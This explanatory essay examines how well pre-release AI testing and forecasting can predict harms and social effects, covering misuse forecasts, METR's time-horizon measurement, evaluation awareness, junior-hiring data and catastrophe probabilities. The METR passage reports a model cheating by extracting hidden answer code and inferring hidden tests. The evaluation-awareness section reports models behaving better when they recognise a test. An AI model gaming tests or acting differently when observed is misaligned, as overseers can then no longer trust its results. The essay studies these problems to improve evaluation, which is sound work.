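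Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts by running the larger number of requests and comparing the results. They used versions of Claude from 2024, and most of the requests sought instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 and the chance of at least one harmful answer among as many as 500,000. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. In their main test of forecasts for the worst single request, 72 per cent did. Those forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, less than half as often as forecasts from a simpler curve, but the average error corresponded to a factor of about 50.

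This improves on counting passes, but it rests on assumptions that are less likely to hold after release. The test requests and the later ones came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their wording when they learn what works. The line is fitted to only ten points, and a different test set can change its slope. Testers also have to name the behaviour before they can measure its probability, so the method cannot help with harms that nobody has thought of. Finally, popular models answer billions of requests a day. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion means extrapolating across six powers of ten, and Jones and colleagues checked at most three. They argue that reaching that scale takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, and the line may well continue, but nobody has tested it there.

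### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

Developers also test whether a model can do something dangerous at all. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence than a successful one, and its strength depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Testers may rewrite their instructions, give the model software tools, let it try repeatedly, or allow it more computing power to reason before it answers. Any of these can turn a failure into a success without changing the model's parameters.

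Elicitation has become more important because, as Bengio and colleagues report, improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including using more computing power for each answer. A model that fails a test in March may therefore pass it in September because someone has built better software around it. The board's testers had six weeks and a fixed budget, while customers and criminals will have years to work with the model. Kaur makes the related point that harm rates depend on the testing procedure and the scoring rule as well as on the model. A low score shows that the model has at least that much ability, but a better-equipped tester might find more.

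Even this lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that it could not assume this when measuring the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A time horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to work out what the hidden tests contained. The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

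| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None stated |

Counting every cheat as a failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting cheats as successes overstates that ability wherever real work offers no such loophole. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper limit of the confidence interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. A confidence interval reflects chance variation under one scoring rule, and here the choice of rule affected the estimate at least as much.

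METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend. That judgement may be sensible, but it rests on a different kind of evidence from the measurement METR had set out to make. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have found a different rate.

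A randomised trial in a biology laboratory had the opposite problem, because its outcome was easy to score but rarely occurred. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and about half could also use leading chatbots from three companies, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

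Nine completions are too few to show that chatbots do not help novices. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise be. Even a doubling, from five completions to ten, would not have been statistically significant in a trial of this size.

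Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that chatbots multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the one they registered in advance. But it is consistent with another of their findings: on 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, a larger share of the chatbot group completed the step. Probably these chatbots helped a little, and the trial was too small to measure how much.

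The trial also shows why testing a model alone can overstate or understate how much it would help people. Leading models had outscored experts on written biology tests, yet novices struggled to get accurate answers from them, especially when a task required DNA sequences. More practised users, or novices using models from a year later, might have done better. Developers have had to act on similarly inconclusive results. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

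### When a model can recognise a test

All these methods depend on a model behaving in tests as it does in use. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from use "evaluation awareness". It is a problem for testers if the model also behaves better when it detects a test.

Models sometimes remark that they may be in a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, counted such remarks for the UK AI Security Institute. They had models act as research assistants inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5 per cent of cases, or 36.3 per cent when it reasoned in writing first. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 per cent. The researchers found no sabotage by these two models or the two others tested. They cautioned that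 a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of not being caught.

When the researchers asked the models directly to tell test records from real ones, Opus 4.5 did slightly better than Sonnet 4.5. The lower figures for Opus 4.5 therefore do not show that it was less able to recognise tests.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six smaller models with public parameters. They used a score derived from each model's internal activity to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. Given one of each, the best version of the score would correctly identify which was which more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that it was aware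 of being tested. The score hardly predicted which answers would contain such a sign.

Benchmark questions and users' messages also differ in style, so the score may partly reflect that. Heidari and colleagues reduced this problem but could not remove it by deriving the score from pairs of prompts that mention either a real user or an AI evaluator. Their result is still good reason not to assume that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes the same warning. The model's developers compared how often it said it was being tested during safety evaluations with how often it said so in ordinary traffic. The rates were similar except in tests that tried to trick the model into doing things it would normally refuse to do.

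Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. When the experimenters suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, it misbehaved more often. Its good behaviour in the original tests had therefore depended partly on recognising that they were tests.

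A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken the bound given by the rule of three. Suppose the board's model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 clean trials then provide evidence about ordinary use, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 failures a day. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no bound. More tests of the same kind would not help, because they would only confirm how the model behaves when it detects a test. The testers also don't know what share of tests the model recognises. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model frequently remarked that it was being tested, which made the results unreliable.

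### The evaluation gap and how far it can close

The "evaluation gap" is the difference between what tests before release show and how a system performs, or what harm it does, once people use it. Bengio and colleagues consider reliable testing harder than it was a year earlier, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until after release. Tests can also overstate a model's usefulness, as in the biology trial, where the model helped less in the laboratory than its test results suggested.

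Better tests can close part of the gap. Souly and colleagues made their test environment more realistic by copying the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On ordinary programming tasks, the models could barely tell the copy from real use, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. The sabotage scenarios remained easier to spot because the task itself was unusual. Souly and colleagues argue that a model given the same task in real use would also suspect a test, so its behaviour in the test could still be representative. This holds only if the task is equally unusual in real use. Once companies routinely let models do safety research, models may become less suspicious of such tasks in real use but remain suspicious in the tests.

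Monitoring after release can contribute more, because real use supplies far more trials than any laboratory. If 10 million uses passed in a day without a failure, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 10 million. The requests would also be genuine, which removes most of the doubt about whether the test resembles real use. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real requests to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. Incident reports can also reveal harms that nobody had thought to test for.

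These benefits depend on someone noticing the failures. Users may complain about a wrong drug dose, but they won't report good advice on making a poison. OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol caught the model misbehaving, which reassured METR because it suggested that the company would also catch something worse. METR said a much cleaner record from a future model could make it more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders cannot settle this with ordinary tests before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

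Monitoring also requires failures to learn from. That is reasonable when failures are frequent, mild and reversible, because the developer can use early cases to prevent many later ones. It is a poor approach when the first failure could kill many people, or when the model's parameters are already public. Littlewood and Strigini considered the same choice for aircraft software that no feasible test could validate. A society can deploy such a system with limited confidence, relax the requirement at first, or not deploy it. They held that deciding to relax the requirement is a social and political judgement about acceptable risk.

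## Can the long-run social effects of AI be foreseen?

Resolving every technical doubt about its new model would not let the board predict how the release will affect wages, schools or courts over twenty years. Even if the board knew how often the model would make a mistake on any request, and those rates never changed, the effects would also depend on what people do with the model and how they respond to one another.

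### What a perfectly understood model leaves open

Tests of an AI model don't measure how people and institutions will adapt to it. Suppose a model drafts contracts and makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 100. Lawyers who read each draft closely catch nine in ten of these mistakes, so 1 contract in 1,000 goes out with a mistake in it. After a year of mostly good drafts, the lawyers start to skim and catch only three in ten. Now 7 contracts in 1,000 go out with a mistake, although the model hasn't changed. Institutions adapt too, usually more slowly. If contracts become cheap, companies may sign more of them, courts may hear more disputes, and law firms may stop hiring the trainees who used to write first drafts.

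A deployed model will also interact with many other systems. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) start from Herbert Simon's definition of a complex system as one whose parts interact so intricately that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction would find it hard to infer the behaviour of the whole. For example, a power cut can disable internet equipment, and the loss of the internet can then cause further power cuts. AI adds a particular weakness because many products run on the same few models, so a small defect in one model can appear at once in every product that uses it. Kolt and colleagues argue largely by analogy with power grids, markets and epidemics, which supports the claim that such cascades are possible more than the claim that they are likely. They accept that an AI system with few connections to others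 probably poses less severe risks.

Forecasts are a further complication, because people act on them. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers consult the predictions, which influences the prices they agree on, and those prices influence the next predictions. Computer scientists call this "performative prediction". Imagine an economist who publishes a forecast that AI will eliminate f per cent of junior accounting jobs within five years. Some students read it and choose other courses, and firms that cannot find trainees automate more of the work. The true loss, in per cent, might then be:

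loss = 10 + 0.5 × f

Suppose AI would cause a loss of 10 per cent if no forecast were published, and each percentage point an economist forecasts adds half a point because people react to it. If she forecasts 10 per cent, the loss is 15. If she foresees that and forecasts 15, the loss is 17.5. A forecast of 20 would come true, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, but half of that loss would result from the forecast itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that forecasters can often allow for the influence of their public forecasts, so such forecasts are not bound to fail. But the economist would have to know how strongly people respond to her, and other forecasters are publishing too.

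Less exact visions of the future may have similar effects. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) discusses earlier research on policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable. The earlier researchers argued that such visions become hard to abandon, because investments require returns and promises create pressure to fulfil them. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves compare one manifesto-like text from each of three camps: people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, people who want to speed it up, and critics of its present harms. This comparison can show how the camps picture the future, but it can't show how much those pictures have changed policy.

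Finally, some effects depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1995), in *Why Technology Forecasts Often Fail*, described experts who understood a new device and still misjudged its uses. Radio's pioneers expected it to be used where telegraph cables could not run, mainly between ships and shore, and did not think of broadcasting. Lawyers at Bell Laboratories hesitated to patent the laser because they saw no use for it in telephony. The laser later transformed telephony, but only in combination with optical fibre, so even complete knowledge of lasers would not have been enough to predict this change.

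Rosenberg was collecting failed forecasts, and a list of failures cannot show how often forecasts succeed. Nordström quotes the philosopher Martin Carrier, who thinks we can foresee the course of technology in a "coarse-grained and defeasible manner". In 1900, an observer could have predicted that cars would replace many horses, though probably not that they would lead to out-of-town shopping centres. Sometimes a decision requires only coarse foresight. If a model can write essays, a school can predict that pupils will use it to write theirs, without needing a theory of AI's effects on civilisation.

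### Collingridge's dilemma

Releasing a technology with unpredictable effects and correcting mistakes as they appear often fails, as David Collingridge (1980) explained in *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, other technologies, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. The "evidence dilemma" is a similar problem, and Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench a rule that does not work.

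Collingridge's dilemma can make a failure to act on early warnings look like unavoidable ignorance. Leaded petrol is an example. Fuel companies began selling it in the United States in 1923. Public-health scientists warned in the 1920s, when control was still easy, that lead from exhausts could poison the public, but they lacked proof, and the industry had money and a persuasive product. By the time the government started to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, car makers had designed engines for it and refiners had built plants to produce it, and the phase-out took about two decades.

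Controlling a technology after it is widely used can also be easier than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, a group of gases, could damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers were already using them in refrigerators and spray cans across the world, yet governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the agreement worked. A small number of companies made the gases, and substitutes were feasible. The difficulty of late control therefore depends partly on how a technology is built and sold. A company can still withdraw an AI model years after its release if it has kept the parameters to itself. Collingridge advised keeping options open by preferring technologies whose mistakes are easy to find and correct.

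A more troubling gap in the dilemma is the assumption that a technology's effects become clear once it is widely used. People may still disagree about AI's effects long after those effects have begun.

### A dispute about effects that have already begun

Young people in the United States have found it harder to get a first job since about 2022, and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that the losses are concentrated in occupations where AI can do much of the work. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that working from home explains more. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* argues that graduates' difficulties began too early for AI to be the cause. The three use different data.

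| Source | Data | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, to June 2026 | Employment of 22–25-year-olds in occupations more and less exposed to AI | A 19% shortfall in the more exposed occupations |
| Lambert and Schindler | 243 million hires (from résumés) and 407 million job advertisements in four countries, 2017–2025 | Junior share of hires, set against exposure to AI and to remote work | Each exposure alone predicts a fall of about 5 points; together, remote work still does but AI often does not |
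| Employ America | A monthly survey of US households | Unemployment of recent graduates and of other workers | Graduates were losing ground before AI tools spread |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could take over or speed up, according to ratings of individual tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than it would have been had it grown as it did in the other three (1 − 0.89/1.10). Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not dismissing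 more, and was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace a task rather than to help with it. Total employment grew by about 6 per cent across the sample and by 4 per cent in the most exposed group.

The remote-work explanation also has a plausible mechanism. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners whom they rarely meet, so a firm with many people at home has a reason to hire experienced staff. But much the same occupations are exposed to remote work and to AI. Lambert and Schindler report a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two exposures, with software developers near the top of both lists and electricians near the bottom. To separate the causes, economists must rely heavily on occupations that are much more exposed to one than to the other. Lawyers and family therapists can often work from home but have relatively little exposure to AI, while bank tellers and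 receptionists are relatively exposed to AI but can seldom work from home.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the more AI-exposed occupations had done worse even among jobs that people cannot do from home. In their main comparison, young workers' employment in the most and least exposed groups had diverged by 18 percentage points, and adjusting for remote work reduced this only to 15. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis on the payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. The disagreement therefore seems to come largely from differences in the data or in the definition of "junior", which meant a worker's age in one analysis and the level of the job in the other.

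There are rival explanations besides remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap halved to 9. It is unclear from this figure whether education is a separate cause, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted schooling, or part of how AI has its effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 points of their 30-point relative fall since mid-2020 only reversed that boom. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was only 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data, although the two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early descriptive indicators rather than estimates of what AI has caused.

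Other evidence is just as hard to interpret. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment rose among young people both with and without degrees, and infers that AI is probably not responsible. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find the gap in occupations that employ few graduates, so this inference is weak. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms in which those that spent most on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 per cent over two years. That counts against the idea that AI generally replaces beginners, but successful firms may both buy more AI and hire more people. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports no rise in AI exposure among the unemployed, and describes its findings as compatible with either AI or a weak labour market harming young workers.

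The two main explanations for the relative fall in junior hiring, AI and remote work, may not be separate. The fall began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and this timing favours remote work as the cause. However, Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work split junior jobs into written, routine tasks that software could later take over. If so, there may be no clear way to determine what share of the loss is due to AI.

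AI has probably contributed to the shortfall in the most exposed occupations, but its share could be small or large. Records of every worker's age and occupation would narrow the range. These effects appeared in less than four years, in a country with unusually good data, and jobs are easy to count. Effects on how people learn, or on who holds political power, will take longer to appear and be harder to measure.

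### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think ignorance of distant effects threatens any attempt to judge actions by their results. James Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. Sparing her looks like a good deed, but one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Small acts regularly have far-reaching effects, because they change who meets whom and when, and therefore which children are born. Lenman argued that the consequences we can see are a tiny part of the whole, and so give us almost no idea which action has the best consequences overall.

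Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, answered him for one large class of cases. Write the expected difference between releasing a model and holding it back as:

difference = near effects + Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value of a possible distant outcome, pᵢ is its probability if the board releases the model, and qᵢ is its probability if the board doesn't. Suppose instead that the board is choosing whether to announce the release at noon or at one o'clock. The choice will alter thousands of people's afternoons and eventually who is born, and one of those people may become a tyrant. But there is no reason to think a tyrant is more likely if the board announces at noon, because any story in which that leads to disaster is matched by an equally credible one about one o'clock. If pᵢ and qᵢ now stand for the probabilities given noon and one o'clock, they are equal, and every term of the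 sum is zero. Greaves calls this "simple cluelessness". The actual distant effects may be enormous and need not balance, but they cancel in expectation, so the board can decide on the near effects alone.

Lenman had distrusted this reply because it relies on the rule that possibilities are equally likely when we know of no difference between them. That rule gives contradictory answers when people divide up the possibilities in different ways. Greaves accepted that the general rule has this fault but thought some restricted version must be right where the possibilities mirror each other so exactly.

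"Complex cluelessness" lacks this symmetry. The board has some reason to think that an early release would be good in the long run, because people would get used to AI and discover its faults while systems are still fairly weak. It also has some reason to think that an early release would be bad, because rivals would hurry and test less. The two arguments are not symmetrical, and it is unclear how to weigh them, so the board has no justification for setting pᵢ equal to qᵢ.

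Suppose the distant effects are worth either +100 or −100, and the evidence supports any probability of the good result between 0.4 and 0.6, a range called an imprecise probability. The expected distant effect then lies anywhere from −20 to +20. In the board's original calculation, the near effects of a release were worth 4 more than holding back, so the total runs from −16 to +24. If the company improved the model and raised the near effects to 5, the total would run from −15 to +25, and the board still could not tell whether releasing was better than holding back. In an ordinary tie, any small improvement to one option would make it the better choice.

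In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen compares a charity that prevents malaria with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. He applies a rule called maximality, which permits an option unless some other option does better on every probability in the range. Saving lives has large and disputed indirect effects, for example on population, and if these leave the range wide enough, maximality does not require a donor to prefer the malaria charity. Many readers will think the reasoning has gone wrong somewhere, but it is hard to say whether the fault lies in the rule, the use of a range, or the attempt to count every effect for all time.

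Even if the board is clueless about whether to release a model, it can still have grounds for some choices about how to release it. If an improvement leaves the distant effects unchanged, the improved model is better than the original by 1 at every probability in the range. The board can therefore have a firm reason to fix a known fault even if it has no idea whether the release will benefit the next century.

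Unawareness makes this harder, because people who think of an outcome they had overlooked may have to do more than add it to their calculations. One proposal is that they should assign the new possibility some probability and keep the relative probabilities of the old ones the same. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule in *Beyond Uncertainty*, since a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. If the board learns that rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers, it has a new outcome to consider, and it should also raise the probability it had already given to rivals soon catching up.

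### Three ways to decide anyway

The simplest reply is to rely only on effects near enough to predict. This is sound in cases of simple cluelessness, and Lenman defended something similar on moral grounds, arguing that people have duties to those around them that do not depend on the sum of all consequences. In complex cases, however, ignoring the distant effects amounts to valuing them at zero, and the evidence supports zero no better than −20 or +20. Governments that judged coal by its effects over five years would have counted warmth and jobs but missed most of the damage to the climate.

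Another reply is to pursue intermediate goals that seem useful in almost any future, such as competent public institutions, an educated population and peace between major powers. This requires less foresight than predicting final outcomes. A school board cannot predict how AI will change schooling by 2050, but it can avoid weakening teachers' ability to notice and respond to problems. Intermediate goals can have mixed effects, since strong institutions that correct mistakes could also keep a bad government in power. Still, the case for these goals draws on long experience with many technologies, while a forecast of AI's effects in 2050 has no comparable evidence to support it.

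The last reply is that the board should use its best estimate. It has to decide either way, and if it releases the model, it is acting as though good distant effects were likely enough to justify release. On this view, it may as well state a probability, so that others can criticise it and the board can revise it. But two equally careful directors might settle on 0.4 and 0.6. With near effects of 4, the first would calculate −16 and vote to hold back, while the second would calculate +24 and vote to release. A single estimate does not show that such a small difference in judgment can reverse the decision. This problem is especially severe for numerical forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

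None of these replies removes cluelessness about long-run effects, and they suit different decisions. Near-term effects are a reasonable guide when a model resembles earlier ones and the company can withdraw it. Robust goals deserve more weight in a decision that will shape institutions for decades, because the effects of a wrong estimate would last as long as those institutions.

### Does slow diffusion leave time to correct course?

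All this would matter less if AI changed society gradually, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue it will in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, and to spread as those did. After a new model is released, companies must build products around it, people must learn to use them, and organisations must rearrange their work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned whole factories around many small motors. Safety rules and the need for evidence slow adoption further in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect society to have time to notice harms and respond, and they recommend making it more resilient rather than trying to predict distant disasters.

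The adoption figures can be interpreted in more than one way. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that someone who asks a chatbot one question counts the same in such figures as someone who has reorganised a job around it, and that a computer cost far more to try. They cite an estimate, based on a 2024 American survey, that people used generative AI for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. That estimate is now old, but the payroll data to June 2026 show employment still growing in the most exposed occupations, which fits gradual change better than sudden upheaval.

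Critics object that some harms could grow quickly from a small beginning. Kolt and colleagues compare them to an epidemic, in which the harm from delay multiplies while the burden of early action only adds up. If a fault in automated trading software affects one firm today and the number of affected firms doubles every week, a regulator who waits ten weeks for better evidence will face a fault in about 1,000 firms. Some developments could also bypass the slow stages. An AI company that uses its own models to speed up its research does not have to wait for hospitals or law firms to reorganise, and Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly accelerate dramatically in this way before 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that faster research would quickly turn into power over the outside world, because putting a discovery to use still takes time.

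A slow change can also be hard to reverse. If firms hire few beginners for ten years, they will have too few experienced staff in the decade after that, and no policy can quickly supply the missing experience. Having time to respond helps only if people can tell what is going wrong. Lambert and Schindler think that if remote work is the main cause of the fall in junior hiring, managing beginners better could largely repair it, but that if AI is the main cause, much more drastic policies would be needed. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, a government that wanted to act would still have to guess which was the main cause.

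## Can a probability be put on an AI catastrophe?

People who work on AI often give a probability, called "p(doom)", that it will cause a catastrophe. Their figures run from almost zero to almost 100 per cent, partly because they have different events in mind. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

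Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined, so two surveys from 2026 could both be right despite their very different results. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that another expert panel's median estimate was a 0.3 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030.

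### The case against giving a number

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on any estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past frequencies, a reliable causal model or a record of accurate forecasts, and that nobody has any of these for extinction caused by AI. They reissued the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in October 2026 and added that the newer estimates are no more rigorous.

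An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a "reference class". No past event closely resembles extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far would not help much either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the trend would probably imply a very low risk, but only for present technology, not the future systems that worry people.

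A causal model can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable model for AI, because the outcome depends on technical progress and government rather than on physics alone.

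That leaves the forecaster's record, which they say cannot show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million risk. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would score better.

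That number is so large because, in the example, the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred is about an event with a probability below 1 per cent. If both answered the same questions, all about events that rare, a little over 1,000 questions would be enough. Such a test is feasible for floods or bank failures, but the forecaster would still have to explain why skill at predicting those events carries over to AI.

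Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one can in principle give a probability to a unique event, and Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's panels. They object to governments imposing burdensome policies based on estimates that nobody can justify to the people burdened. But they also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This is also a judgement about the probability of that unprecedented event, and it has no better basis than the estimates they criticise.

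### Does every decision imply odds?

In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and soon afterwards the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, treated a probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes something. One can find it without a reference class, by asking which bets the person would accept. The person's beliefs must still be consistent. Suppose a director would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if AI causes a catastrophe this century, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. She would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever happened. She can avoid guaranteed losses like this only if her odds obey the rules of probability.

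On this view, the board cannot avoid probabilities by declining to state one. Suppose it values an uneventful release at 10, holding the model back at 0 and a catastrophe at −10,000. If p is the probability that a release leads to catastrophe, releasing is better when:

(1 − p) × 10 + p × (−10,000) > 0

p < 10 / 10,010, or about 1 in 1,000

A board that releases the model is therefore acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below about 1 in 1,000, whether or not it says so.

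This is a good reply to anyone who thinks such probabilities are meaningless, but it does not make them reliable. One director could put the chance at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in a million without either being inconsistent. The board's choice also shows only that it acts as if p were below a threshold, which depends on how bad it considers a catastrophe. It is also unclear what a bet on extinction would reveal, since nobody would be left to collect.

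A middle position is to give a range, known as an imprecise probability, on the grounds that the evidence doesn't support any single figure within it. A range can also show how much evidence is behind an estimate. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in half of 10,000 tosses and someone who knows only that a coin may be bent might both put the chance of heads at 50 per cent. Using ranges, the first could say "very close to 50 per cent" and the second "between 20 and 80 per cent".

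A range of probabilities also has a meaning in terms of bets. Suppose a director thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 0.1 and 10 per cent, and she can buy or sell a ticket that pays $1,000 if one happens. She would buy the ticket for less than $1 and sell it for more than $100, but at any price in between she need not do either. If she instead put the chance at exactly 2 per cent, she would buy below $20 and sell above $20.

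New evidence changes every probability in the range. Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control, and the director thinks such an incident is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Multiplying the odds by ten raises 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent, and 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. She has good reason to worry more, but her range now spans more percentage points. If she had refused to rule anything out and started with every probability between 0 and 100 per cent, her range would have stayed the same and she would have learned nothing from the incident.

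The weak point of this approach is the choice of limits. If the evidence cannot justify a figure of 2 per cent, it is hard to see how it could justify limits of exactly 0.1 and 10 per cent. Defenders can answer that someone who gives rough limits claims less than someone who gives a single figure. That seems right, but the board still needs a way to choose when the best action depends on which probability in the range is correct.

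### What forecasters have said

Some researchers have tried to get better estimates by making people defend them. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They tried to change one another's minds, and those who succeeded earned money.

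The AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. Members of each group also disagreed with one another. Among the AI experts, a quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less, and a quarter gave 12 per cent or more. Few participants changed their minds. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the median was 10 per cent, but the survey's question also covered "extreme disempowerment".

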